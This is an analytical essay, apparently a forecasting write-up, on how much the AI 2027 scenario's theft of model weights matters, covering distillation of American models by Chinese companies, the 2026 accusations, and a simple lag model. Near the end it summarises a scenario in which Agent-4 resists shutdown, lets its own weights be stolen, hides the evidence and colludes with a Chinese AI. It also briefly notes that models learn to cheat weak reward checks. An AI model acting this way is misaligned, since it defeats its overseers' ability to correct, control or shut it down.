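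Spending is consistent with this. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. China has put more emphasis on robots. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a major priority in the latest five-year plan. But low spending on AI could also reflect a lack of chips and capital, as Chan acknowledges, so it isn't strong evidence about what Beijing would do if it had more of both.

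The companies' aims differ from the government's. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI. Lambert, who has visited many Chinese AI companies, thinks most of them are trying to build the most capable models they can, much like OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese companies released their models openly because they needed users and attention. Their ambitions may be enough to keep China only six months behind the US without any national programme.

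A national programme that pooled chips would do more to narrow the gap. But in July 2026 Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI and to spreading the technology around the world. A government with that policy has little reason to take chips from Alibaba and ByteDance and give them to one secretive company, as happens in the story. Without pooled chips, even a stolen model would soon be of little help.

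Beijing could change its mind quickly, especially if American AI began to look like a military threat. Epoch AI sees signs in the five-year plan that Beijing's interest in AGI is already growing. But it would have to change its mind early enough to move the chips, and in AI 2027 China's leader makes that decision by mid-2026.

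## Copying a model through its outputs instead of stealing it

Chinese companies also learn directly from American models. Anyone who can ask a model questions can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Distillation requires neither the model's weights nor a spy inside the company. If it worked well enough, DeepCent could have kept up with OpenBrain without stealing Agent-2.

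### How distillation works

Distillation is an ordinary technique. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) gives the example of Google, which trains its cheap Gemini Flash models on the outputs of larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models for research. American companies object when competitors distil their models, and their terms of service forbid it.

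Suppose a company wants its model to write better code. It sends a large number of programming tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and filters the answers, for instance by running each program and discarding the ones that fail. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers. Developers call this last step supervised fine-tuning. It also works with answers written by people, and American companies pay experts in fields such as medicine and finance to write them. A model's answers are much cheaper.

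CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes other uses. Developers can include the teacher's text in the student's initial training data, use the teacher to remove errors and duplicates from other training data, and have it grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A weak model can check a simple sum, but it takes a strong one to judge whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another language. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer, so many American companies hide it from their customers.

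Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015, and it requires more than answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. If the teacher gives token x the probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), training reduces

−Σ p(x) log q(x)

at each position, where the sum covers all possible tokens. The student learns the teacher's second and third choices as well as its first. A company that has only the teacher's text can reduce only −log q(x) for the token the teacher actually wrote. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert points out that outsiders can't use the original method on American models, because the companies selling access don't reveal the necessary information.

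A company with stolen weights could use the original method, read all of the model's reasoning, and ask as many questions as its chips allowed, with nobody watching. Above all, it would have a finished model immediately. Toner told the senators that a developer can't steal a model wholesale through distillation, but can use it to speed up or skip some phases of training. A company that distils still needs a good model of its own to start from, and that model improves mostly on the kinds of tasks the company asked about.

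### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of a larger campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June.

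| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000–25,000 per exchange | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

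The token figures extend Lambert's rough estimate of 150–400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, which relies on a guess about the length of an exchange. The exchange counts are Anthropic's lower bounds and cover only what that one company detected, so the total across all American models is probably larger.

The US government also made this charge in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claimed that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of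 U.S. AI models*). They said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and K3.

The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that the government directed them. The agencies also disputed the well-known figure of $5.6 million for training DeepSeek's model, because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation.

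In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on what its companies have extracted from American models. The report adds little independent evidence for this. It draws on the September advisory, and its own investigation was mainly about why American companies use Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere as examples of such companies.

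The most specific accusation concerns Kimi K3. Six days after Moonshot announced the model, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable for it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). If this is true, Moonshot can only have used Fable's answers in the last stage of K3's training. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later it suspended access for everyone, after the Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) shows that the restrictions were still in place on 23 June. Fable 5 was therefore available for at most 26 days before Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, far less than the roughly three months a large training run takes. K3's basic abilities must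 have come from somewhere else, possibly including older American models.

### China's reply and the evidence from the models

In April the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

The Chinese government gave its fullest answer after the accusation about K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* says that the United States has no evidence and applies a double standard, since many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also says the accusation ignores how soon Chinese models come out after American ones. This timing argument is reasonable for Fable 5 and K3, but not for distillation in general, because a company can learn from models that have been on sale for a year.

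Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study, led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that tested how readily Chinese models would reveal a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. The models could have picked up these names from the internet, which is full of text by ChatGPT and Claude, so their answers don't prove that the developers deliberately distilled those models. But Anthropic also says it traced traffic to named researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. Together, the evidence makes it very likely that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, though how much they gain is much less clear.

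### How much a student learns

The best public data come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compared the results on three tests: AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (easier mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
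| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The active parameters are those a model uses for each token. Even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's ability on MATH, but it keeps very little on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. No student matches R1 on any of the tests, and the losses are largest on the harder ones. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad range of abilities.

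Epoch AI also estimated that, without distillation, the Qwen models would have needed several times as much initial training to reach these scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. This gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of test, so Epoch AI looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. But its developers also used other methods, so sixfold is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's smaller models provide another hint. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, although the smaller model probably has several times fewer parameters and does worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

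Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation makes a company's compute go several times as far, but less than ten times. That would be a large part of what Chinese companies need. They have to make up a factor of about five beyond what falling costs give them, so a factor of three from distillation would leave less than a factor of two to find elsewhere. However, this calculation overstates the benefit of distillation, because companies also use compute for experiments, and a teacher model's answers don't replace most of those.

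### Whether the quantities are large enough

A student model doesn't need much data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 would take about 4 billion tokens, and CNAS cites Epoch's estimate that R1's own supervised fine-tuning used 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that the tokens taken from Claude exceed this by orders of magnitude, even when divided among the three companies. But the companies took very different amounts. MiniMax's exchanges contain 20 to 50 times as many tokens as R1's fine-tuning data, while DeepSeek's contain about half as many at most. Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model, but thought the amounts MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve theirs.

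CNAS also argues that distillation spares Chinese companies' chips, because American data centres generate the answers. The direct saving in chip time is probably small. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters (an invented figure) would need 1.6 × 10^23 operations to generate 400 billion tokens. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, this would take less than 2% of the chip time of a training run of 10^26 operations. The company gains mainly from the quality of the answers, which reflects the compute and research that went into the teacher. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, particularly for companies that have money but can't buy enough chips.

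To measure the effect of distillation more accurately, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing Chinese and American test scores doesn't settle the matter. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and science and worse at abstract puzzles, but this might be because programming is easy to distil or because Chinese companies concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

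The timing of China's progress is some evidence against the strongest claims about distillation. In SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The US agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before them. The gap then widened while several were under way, so distillation evidently didn't guarantee that China would keep pace. However, distilled data takes months to appear in a released model, so the campaigns of late 2025 may have contributed to the strong Chinese models of summer 2026.

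CNAS replies that successful companies in a very competitive market wouldn't spend so much on distillation if it didn't work. But their spending shows only that distillation is worth what it costs, and a few million exchanges cost little compared with training a model. Toner considers several other factors at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers. The agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese strategy goes further than the public evidence supports.

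### What has to come from reinforcement learning

The main technical reason to doubt that distillation is enough is that developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts, because another model's solutions contain steps the student would rarely take. According to Lambert, generating the student's attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a company short of chips can't avoid needing that compute by distilling.

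Distilled examples are most useful just before this stage, because reinforcement learning works badly on problems the student almost never solves. Suppose the student solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, and the company gives it 64 tries. It has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.999^64) of succeeding at least once. If every try fails, all 64 get the same reward, and under DeepSeek's GRPO method the student learns nothing from them. If distilled examples raise its success rate to one in 20, that 6% chance rises to 96%.

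A company without a teacher can also get started by having the student make a very large number of attempts and training it on the few that succeed. In this example, each success would at first take 1,000 attempts instead of 20, and so 50 times the chip time, but the disadvantage would shrink as the student improved. DeepSeek trained a version of R1, called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without any example solutions. It learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd habits.

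Getting started is also rarely the hardest part. Companies need a wide variety of difficult problems, software that keeps thousands of chips busy, and reliable ways to check the answers, because a model that finds a way to cheat a badly designed check will learn to cheat. Chinese companies have to solve these problems themselves, so losing access to American models would slow them down but wouldn't stop most of their progress.

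Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, suggested that Chinese companies use the best American models to grade their student models' attempts during reinforcement learning, which could make distillation more useful. In a July 2026 discussion for Interconnects, Lambert objected that a large training run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, and that grading them all with Fable or GPT-5.6 would be extremely expensive and slow. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would cover only a small part of one such run. Alibaba's 28.8 million would be enough for some runs of this size if each exchange graded one attempt, but grading isn't among their reported uses. A company could still use the American model only for the few problems its own models can't grade.

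Researchers also don't know how to choose the best teacher. Lambert said that one of the best open datasets for teaching reasoning comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and that attempts to improve on it with stronger teachers have generally failed. If older teachers work about as well, access to the newest American models matters less than it seems. But MiniMax apparently valued that access. When Anthropic released a new Claude during MiniMax's campaign, the company moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

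Lambert thinks Chinese companies gain a few months in a particular skill by distilling from an American model that is unusually good at it. He has a stake in this, since he helped build Olmo 3, which used distillation, and wants the practice to stay legal for American companies. But his estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's, and both are more modest than the government's account. It also fits thezvi's judgement that K3 is closest to the frontier in its later training, where distillation helps most.

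### Models that outsiders can't query

Even a gain of a few months would be valuable to DeepCent. But Chinese companies can distil only models they can query, and OpenBrain does not release Agent-2.

If a leader uses a model internally for h months before selling access, and a follower needs another c months to learn from its answers, the follower matches the model's abilities h + c months after the leader first had them. For real American companies, h is often a few months or less. OpenBrain never sells access to Agent-2, so this formula doesn't apply to it.

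DeepCent could distil weaker substitutes. In July 2027 OpenBrain's American competitors release models that approach Agent-2, and OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of the model it has had since March. Even if DeepCent needed only a month to distil Agent-3-mini, it would be more than five months behind in August on the skills it copied. That lag would mean a much larger gap in ability than the same lag in 2026, because OpenBrain's research is much faster in 2027.

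DeepCent could do better by combining distillation with its own research. A distilled model can even overtake the model it learned from. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes this largely to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. But Anthropic had access to those versions before anyone outside the company, and DeepCent would have no such access to Agent-2.

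Spies could also steal an unreleased model's answers instead of its weights. Four billion tokens of text, the amount needed to distil R1, take up about 16 gigabytes, less than 1% of a two-terabyte file of weights. Even with OpenBrain's later security limiting how fast thieves can copy data, taking that much would require about three and a half hours. DeepCent would probably need far more text to copy the skills of an AI researcher, and the result would be worse than Agent-2. Still, a company that guards its weights closely but is lax with its internal records could lose a good part of a model's value. Toner mentions a similar case from April 2026, when hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

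### What the release restrictions of 2026 suggest

In 2026 American companies began to hold back some of their best models, though mainly because the models could help hackers. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* dates the change to April, when Anthropic gave only limited access to Mythos. In June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. The GPT-5.6 restriction lasted 13 days, according to Compliance Week. Fable 5 was on general sale again by mid-July, when Gordon (2026) called it the most advanced widely available model in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*.

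Delays of days or weeks add little to a lag of several months. Mythos is a better test because Anthropic restricted it for longer, and the result is discouraging for anyone relying on secrecy. The House committees cite a September report by an American AI developer that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier, so Z.ai had caught up in this one important skill without being able to simply buy access to the model.

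Z.ai may have done it through its own reinforcement learning, which suits hacking because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Or it may have learned from similar models. The September advisory accuses Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. A third possibility is that someone in China had access to Mythos. AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos* summarises a report by the news site Semafor that the White House feared a China-linked group had obtained access, but nobody has confirmed it.

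The second explanation suggests that one company can't do much to prevent copying by withholding its model if a competitor sells one nearly as good. In AI 2027, OpenBrain avoids this problem until July because it has a clear lead. If the leading American companies were equally advanced, as Lifland now thinks is likely, they would all have to keep their best models internal to stop China from training on those models' outputs.

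In *Moonshot's Red Queen*, mtslive says there was a good case before K3 that open models trailed the public release of American models by six months. If so, each month of restricted access delays the followers by a month. mtslive thinks K3 may have weakened the case for restricting access, because the gap now looks shorter. Mythos also suggests this, though only for hacking. SCSP reports that K3 scores 158 on Epoch AI's index, still below the 161 that scaling01 estimated for Mythos Preview.

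Companies also have a strong reason to keep selling access, since the revenue pays for chips. In February Lambert expected no leading company to stop offering its models to outside developers any time soon. In July his colleague Florian Brand thought the best models were becoming less accessible, first in hacking and biology, while slightly weaker ones were becoming a cheap commodity. The September advisory proposes that companies keep selling access but subtly alter the answers they give customers they suspect of distillation. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

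A company has less reason to sell access to a model once the model can do much of the company's research. Selling access then uses chips that could be running more AI researchers, and it lets competitors train on the outputs of a better model. In AI 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research ten times faster by June 2027, so keeping a model internal for one extra month gives OpenBrain ten months of algorithmic research at the ordinary pace before anyone else can start to copy the model through its outputs.

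## The AI 2027 race worked out again without the theft

If China never gets Agent-2, DeepCent's position depends on how fast it can do research with its own chips and how much it can copy. A short formula combines the two to roughly estimate what the theft adds. Its inputs are guesses within wide ranges, so the results are only illustrative.

### A simple model of the lag

As in the earlier calculation from chip shares, DeepCent follows OpenBrain's path at a fraction c of its speed. By copying, it also closes a share s of its remaining lag each month. If L is the lag in months, it changes each month by

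(1 − c) − sL

With c at 0.7, DeepCent falls another 0.3 months behind every month. If copying recovers 5% of the lag each month (s = 0.05), a six-month lag stays constant, because copying also recovers 0.3 months. The gain from copying grows with the lag because a company that is further behind has more to copy. Copying means everything that passes from the leader to the follower after February 2027, including published methods, gossip, distillation and stolen secrets.

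After T months, the lag is

L(T) = L* + (L₀ − L*) × e^(−sT), where L* = (1 − c) / s

L₀ is the starting lag, and L* is the lag at which the two effects balance. Without copying, the lag is L₀ + (1 − c)T.

The calculation starts in February 2027. Dean expected DeepCent to be six months behind until the theft, so L₀, the starting lag in months, is 6 without the theft and 0 with it. Zero is slightly too low, because DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running well.

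If China pools its chips, its share of them suggests a range for c with 0.7 in the middle. That value also gives lags quite close to those in the scenario. With the theft and no copying, the formula gives a lag of 1.8 months in August, 2.1 in September, 2.4 in October and 2.7 in November. The lag in the scenario is two months from August to October, and the AI Futures Project puts it at three months in November in the ending where OpenBrain races on.

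The other ending offers a second check. OpenBrain slows down in October, and DeepCent catches up by December. If OpenBrain had stood still, DeepCent would have needed 2 / 0.7, or about 2.9 months, to make up a two-month lag. DeepCent gets there a little sooner because OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model.

### Where DeepCent would be in September 2027

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers ask the company to shelve Agent-4. By then OpenBrain's progress multiplier is about 50. The table uses a c of 0.7 and shows how far DeepCent would be behind OpenBrain, and which of OpenBrain's earlier models DeepCent's best AI would match.

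| Share of the lag closed by copying each month (s) | Lag with the theft | DeepCent's AI with the theft | Lag without the theft | DeepCent's AI without the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 months | Agent-3 as it was in July, multiplier between 10 and 25 | 8.1 months | Agent-2 as it was in January, multiplier 3 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 months | Agent-3 as it was in late July, multiplier between 10 and 25 | 6.0 months | The first Agent-3, from March, multiplier 4 |
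| 0.2 | 1.1 months | Agent-3 as it was in August, multiplier about 25 | 2.6 months | Agent-3 as it was in late June, multiplier just over 10 |

Without the theft or any copying, DeepCent would spend seven months building an equivalent of the model it had failed to steal. It would finish about when OpenBrain got Agent-4.

With a little copying, DeepCent would be six months behind in September, just as it was in February, but the gap would represent far more research. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4 to about 50 between March and September, so it does seven or eight years' worth of ordinary algorithmic research in that time, compared with only about one year's worth in the six months before the theft. DeepCent would have its first superhuman coder when OpenBrain already had an AI better at research than any human.

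If copying is fast, the race without the theft looks much like the one in the story. DeepCent would be 2.6 months behind instead of two, a difference that someone in Washington relying on intelligence reports might not notice. With copying this fast, the theft would have shortened the lag by only a month and a half.

### How fast copying would have to be

Without the theft, DeepCent would be within three months of OpenBrain in October only if s were at least 0.16, which means that copying alone would have to close about a sixth of the lag every month.

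The history of real Chinese companies gives a rough idea of whether this is realistic. If the lag is steady, copying makes up exactly what the follower loses through slower research, so s = (1 − c) / L, where c is the follower's research speed as a fraction of the leader's and L is the lag in months. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. A company with DeepSeek's share of the world's chips might research at a quarter of the leader's speed, which gives an s of about 0.11. If Chinese companies were researching at 0.7 of the leader's speed, s would be only 0.04. Using the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open models in 2026 raises these values to 0.19 and 0.08.

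Most of this range, but not the top, is below 0.16. So a close race without the theft is possible if Chinese companies have been slow at research and very good at copying, and if China then pools its chips while the copying continues at the same rate. Even at an s of 0.11, pooling would shrink DeepCent's lag from six months in February to a little over four in October, and the lag would eventually settle near three.

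However, copying is likely to become harder in 2027. OpenBrain doesn't sell access to Agent-2, and a company that learns only from released models can hardly get within about four months of the leader. The formula ignores this limit and lets DeepCent keep copying however short the lag becomes. If copying affected only the part of the lag beyond four months, an s of 0.2 would leave DeepCent 5.6 months behind in September without the theft, instead of the 2.6 months the formula gives. With the theft, it would be 2.1 months behind, so the theft would shorten the lag by three and a half months even with fast copying.

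Spies who report on unreleased models could help DeepCent copy them sooner. In AI 2027, China has such spies until August. The case for a close race without stolen weights therefore depends heavily on stolen secrets, and a forecaster who removes the weight theft has to decide whether to keep the spies.

This gives a rough value for D, the difference the theft makes to the probability of a close race. With c at 0.7, a successful theft always leaves DeepCent within three months of OpenBrain in October. If a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that copying would keep DeepCent that close without the theft, D is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The true figure is lower because c is also uncertain, and if it were below about 0.6, the theft wouldn't keep DeepCent within three months unless DeepCent also copied OpenBrain's later work.

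### How the effect of the theft fades

The difference between the lag without the theft and the lag with it is

6 × e^(−sT)

c drops out, because DeepCent loses the same ground through slower research whether or not it has stolen anything. With s at 0.05, half the benefit of the theft is gone after 14 months. With s at 0.2, half is gone after three and a half. If DeepCent couldn't copy at all, it would keep the full six months indefinitely.

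The theft therefore matters most if the important decisions come soon after it. In AI 2027, the oversight committee votes eight months later. But the AI Futures Project thought that progress from a good research assistant to superintelligence, which takes most of 2027 in the story, could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower.

| Speed of progress | Months from the theft to the vote | Effect on the lag if s is 0.05 | Effect on the lag if s is 0.2 |
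|---|---|---|---|
| Five times faster | 1.6 | 5.5 months | 4.4 months |
| As in AI 2027 | 8 | 4.0 months | 1.2 months |
| Five times slower | 40 | 0.8 months | Less than a day |

These figures understate the contrast, since a month also brings less progress when AI develops slowly. In the slowest case with an s of 0.05, the remaining 0.8 months represent as much progress as five days in AI 2027. In the fastest case, five and a half months is longer than the entire time AI takes to reach superintelligence.

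Some other forecasts, including *Why America Wins*, also connect the outcome of the race to the speed of AI development. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, an online scenario, has one branch in which the United States wins and another in which China does, and it attributes the difference to the speed of takeoff. America is ahead in the fast branch, where AI reaches superintelligence within a few months of automating AI research.

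### What the American response does to the lag

So far the two versions of the race have differed only in where DeepCent starts. But in the story the United States also responds to the theft with clearances, tighter security and cyberattacks, and later with wiretaps and stricter chip controls. These responses would reduce both s and c.

Suppose the security response to the theft cut s from 0.2 to 0.05, while without a theft OpenBrain stayed careless and s remained at 0.2. In September DeepCent would be 1.8 months behind with the theft and 2.6 without it, so stealing Agent-2 would have gained it less than a month. By late November it would be further behind than without the theft. This is an extreme case, because the response in the story takes months and America might have tightened its security anyway. But it shows that the theft could help China in the short term and hurt it later, especially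 if China was already copying successfully.

American cyberattacks could also slow DeepCent. The first ones fail in the story, but in the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the attacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% by February 2028. A 25% slowdown would reduce c from 0.7 to about 0.53, so DeepCent would fall behind by nearly half a month every month instead of 0.3 months. The President first authorises such attacks in retaliation for the theft, so they might have begun later without it.

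### The different lags the authors give

The AI Futures Project has given several figures for how far behind China is after the theft, and they don't all agree.

| Source and date in the story | How far behind DeepCent is |
|---|---|
| AI 2027, August to October 2027 | Two months |
| AI 2027, August 2027, calculated from "half the pace" | 3 to 3.5 months |
| AI 2027, November 2027, if OpenBrain races on | Three months |
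| AI 2027, December 2027, if OpenBrain slows down | Level |
| *Why America Wins*, through 2028 | Three to six months |

AI 2027 puts DeepCent at "half the pace" of OpenBrain in August, which is hard to reconcile with a two-month lag. If this means that DeepCent has been moving along OpenBrain's path at half the speed, c is 0.5, and DeepCent loses three months between February and August. The lag would be three and a half months after allowing for the month DeepCent spends getting Agent-2 to run well. DeepCent would then have Agent-3 as it was in late April or May, with a multiplier well below the story's 10.

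"Half the pace" could instead mean that DeepCent is doing half as much research as OpenBrain at that moment, but that would be too fast. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June and is 25 in August, so half its August pace is 1.25 times its June pace. DeepCent would be covering the same ground faster than OpenBrain had, and would be catching up, whereas AI 2027 says the gap is more likely to lengthen. Perhaps "half" is only a loose description of a company with half the chips.

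The range of three to six months is easier to explain. With c at 0.7, no copying and a successful theft, DeepCent's lag would pass three months in December 2027 and six months in October 2028. The range would describe 2028 well, and the two-month lag would be a low point in autumn 2027. But *Why America Wins* doesn't limit the range to 2028, and applying it to October 2027 would make the oversight committee's lead one and a half to three times as long as it is in the story.

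The race also stays surprisingly close in the ending where OpenBrain slows down, and no new theft of weights explains this. After the two companies draw level in December, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent, because the President has had rival American companies sell it most of theirs. In February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. OpenBrain's was around 70 a month earlier, so at that rate of growth DeepCent is only about a week behind. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as it roughly does in Parrack's estimate, DeepCent should be more than a month behind by then, even without the cyberattacks.

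None of these discrepancies is large compared with the uncertainty about 2027, and AI 2027 calls its multipliers rough guesses. But the discrepancies affect estimates of how much the theft matters. The theft and everything after it shorten DeepCent's lag by four months if it ends up two months behind, and by two and a half months if it ends up 3.5 months behind. AI 2027 uses the two-month lag in the story's most important month.

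### Anthropic's race without stolen weights

Anthropic's May 2026 essay *2028* describes two scenarios for the competition in 2028, and neither involves the theft of model weights. In the first, the United States and its allies have closed the gaps in their chip controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing.

In the second scenario, which Anthropic calls "neck-and-neck", Chinese models are only a few months behind. China got this close through distillation, data centres abroad, looser controls on American chips and weak limits on chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies also still use American models to help with their AI research. This gives them part of what DeepCent wanted from Agent-2, a better research assistant than it could build itself, without the risk of theft. It works only while American companies sell access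 to their best research models, which OpenBrain doesn't do.

Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months is about what the simple model gives if copying ends and nothing else changes. Suppose that China was six months behind in May 2026 and that all copying then stopped. By mid-2028, it would be 13.5 months behind if c were 0.7, and 23.5 months behind if c were 0.3. The square-root rule gives the lower value of c for a country with an eleventh of its rival's compute, and 11 to 1 is the ratio Anthropic cites for stricter controls.

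In the neck-and-neck case, a steady three-month lag would require an s of 0.1 if c is 0.7, or 0.23 if c is 0.3. An s of 0.1 is within the range that fits China's record, but a c of 0.7 would require China to pool its chips or get many more of them. An s of 0.23 is above that range. Anthropic adds that a company also needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. Tighter chip controls would therefore lower s as well as c.

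Anthropic's essay is some evidence that informed people can imagine a close race without a theft, but it isn't a forecast and gives no probabilities. Anthropic wrote the two scenarios to show why governments should act on chips and distillation. A theft of weights would have fit that argument poorly, since preventing one is mainly the job of companies like Anthropic.

The essay also uses a looser standard than AI 2027 for calling the race close. Chinese models were already roughly four to eight months behind in 2026, so being a few months behind in 2028 would be only a modest improvement. If AI were developing at its 2026 pace, that lag might reasonably count as neck-and-neck. But in the autumn of AI 2027, a company four months behind would be missing several years' worth of research. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up AI research, but it doesn't say by how much, so we can't tell from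 its second scenario whether DeepCent would have been a serious rival in October 2027.

### The later scenarios

The AI Futures Project returned to its 2027 race in January 2026 with Steven Veld's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Veld changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are one month behind it at the start of 2027, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Veld keeps the AI 2027 timeline because changing too many things at once would make the results hard to interpret.

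China still steals Agent-2 when DeepCent is more than six months behind, and DeepCent trains its copy further under the name Deep-1. The second theft comes in the autumn, when Agent-4, which handles much of OpenBrain's security, expects that the company may shut it down. It lets the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed and hides the evidence. At DeepCent it allies with Deep-1, which by then runs most of the company's research. The American government, unaware of any of this, orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4. By early November China is ahead for the first time.

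This plot depends on stolen weights more than AI 2027 does. With c at 0.7 and no copying, the first theft alone would leave DeepCent about 2.4 months behind in October. DeepCent could overtake the United States after the shutdown only if the next-best American model, Elara-3, was further behind Agent-4 than that. This is possible because Elaris has been falling further behind since the summer, but Veld doesn't say by how much. Without the first theft, DeepCent would be about eight months behind and would have no model comparable to Deep-1 for Agent-4 to cooperate with.

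In Veld's scenario, two American companies are a month behind OpenBrain in January, so OpenBrain's nearest rivals are American whether or not China steals anything. DeepCent is the closest foreign competitor in both cases, but the size of its lag has less effect on how hard OpenBrain feels it must race.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, its largest scenario since *AI 2027*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* is meant as a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

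Neither the project's announcement nor Alexander's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), mentions a theft of weights. In Alexander's account, analysts warn the American government that if it slows down alone, China will continue its own research and gain a dangerous advantage. China agrees to the deal partly because it believes it is losing and would be better off with an enforced tie. The pressure to race therefore comes from a rival that is behind and doing its own research.

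This suggests that the project doesn't need a theft to make the fear of China believable. But the evidence is weak, because Alexander also writes that Plan A starts from a timeline similar to AI 2027's, which could include stolen weights even if they play no part in the summary. After the deal, theft would be nearly impossible, because the regulated data centres have such slow outside connections that copying out a model would take decades. There would also be little reason to try, since the AI trained in them is available to everyone.

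The later date also reduces the theft's effect. If superintelligence is due in 2030, a theft in February 2027 happens about three years before the decisive period. By then, with an s of only 0.05, the theft would shorten China's lag by at most a month.

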